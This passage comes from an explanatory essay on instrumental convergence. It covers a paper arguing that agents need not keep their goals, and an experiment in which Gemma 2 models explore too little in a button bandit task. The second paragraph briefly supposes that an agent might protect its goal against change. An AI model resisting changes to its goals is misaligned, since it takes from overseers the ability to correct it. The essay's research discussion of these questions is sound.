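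Ward, Semler and a co-author go further in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals at all. They reason that an agent is instrumentally irrational only if it fails to take the means to a goal it currently has, and an agent that drops a goal no longer has it. On this view, the agent with the half-finished project has a reason to finish while it still has the goal, but abandoning the goal wouldn't be irrational.

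That is less reassuring than it may seem, because even if rationality permits an agent to give up its goal, it may also permit the agent to protect that goal. An agent that cares about the project's future success might well do so. How an agent responds to a change of goal would then depend on how its designers trained it, which the argument about investment leaves out.

### Language models that settle early

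Many current AI agents are built on language models, which don't necessarily act like the ideal agents in the theorems. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) followed up on earlier reports that such models explore too little. They tested Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. In the main task, the model read a description of a room with colored buttons that paid random amounts, some more than others on average. It then had 50 rounds to earn as much as it could.

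Even when the models reasoned in writing before each choice, the smallest tried only four of the ten buttons on average, and the two larger ones tried 6.5. Without written reasoning, the models tried about 2.5. With 20 buttons, the largest models tried about nine. They mostly stopped trying new buttons after ten rounds and stayed with the best one they had found.

The models did this for different reasons. The smallest tended to repeat whatever action appeared most often in its record of earlier rounds, even if that action earned low rewards. This is closer to habit than to commitment. In a test of this tendency, it chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the largest model.

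The largest model had a different problem, which was failing to act on its own correct calculations. Schmied and colleagues asked it to choose using UCB, a standard method that gives extra credit to options with few trials. The model identified the right button in 87% of its calculations. But when the calculation was correct, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. This is hard to describe as reasoned commitment, because the model had in effect calculated that it should explore.

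The model could also use information once it had it. When the researchers had it try every button once at the start, the largest model did almost as well as UCB. Reinforcement learning, in which the model practices and its successes shape its later behavior, led the smallest model to try more of the buttons. When the researchers gave it a bonus during training for pressing new buttons, the share it tried rose from about 50% to 70%.

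Still, settling early isn't always a mistake. In the test with 20 buttons, the two larger models lost less than UCB over 50 rounds, presumably because UCB begins by trying every button. Schmied and colleagues call this an artifact of the short test, and UCB would probably have overtaken the models in a longer one. But many real decisions also have to produce results quickly, and the cautious exploiters in Levinthal and Schliesmann's simulations tried only seven or eight options out of 100. Whether a model explores too little depends on how long it can use what it finds.

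These experiments don't test Turner and colleagues' prediction either, because a model can explore little without closing off any options. A model that settles on the red button can still press the blue one in the next round. A model can also explore widely and then close off options, for example by trying every door in a building and then walking through one that locks behind it.

The buttons also gave the model no reason to commit, since rewards didn't grow with practice and switching had no penalty. Researchers could change that by making a button's reward grow each time the model presses it in some runs but not in others. They could also vary the number of rounds. A model that commits for good reasons should settle on a button sooner when practice raises the reward, and explore longer when it has more rounds left. If it settles after about ten rounds in every version, it probably isn't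 good at exploring. Researchers could also add buttons that permanently disable others, and see whether the model avoids them when it has nothing to gain from pressing them.

Gemma 2 dates from 2024, and even its largest version is a medium-sized model. Schmied and colleagues expect larger models to behave similarly but didn't test any. If more capable models explore more, Turner and Tadepalli's reasoning suggests that they will also be easier to redirect from one outcome to another. That would make them more likely to keep options open when the environment has the right symmetry. So the fact that small models settle early is weak evidence about what more capable agents will do.
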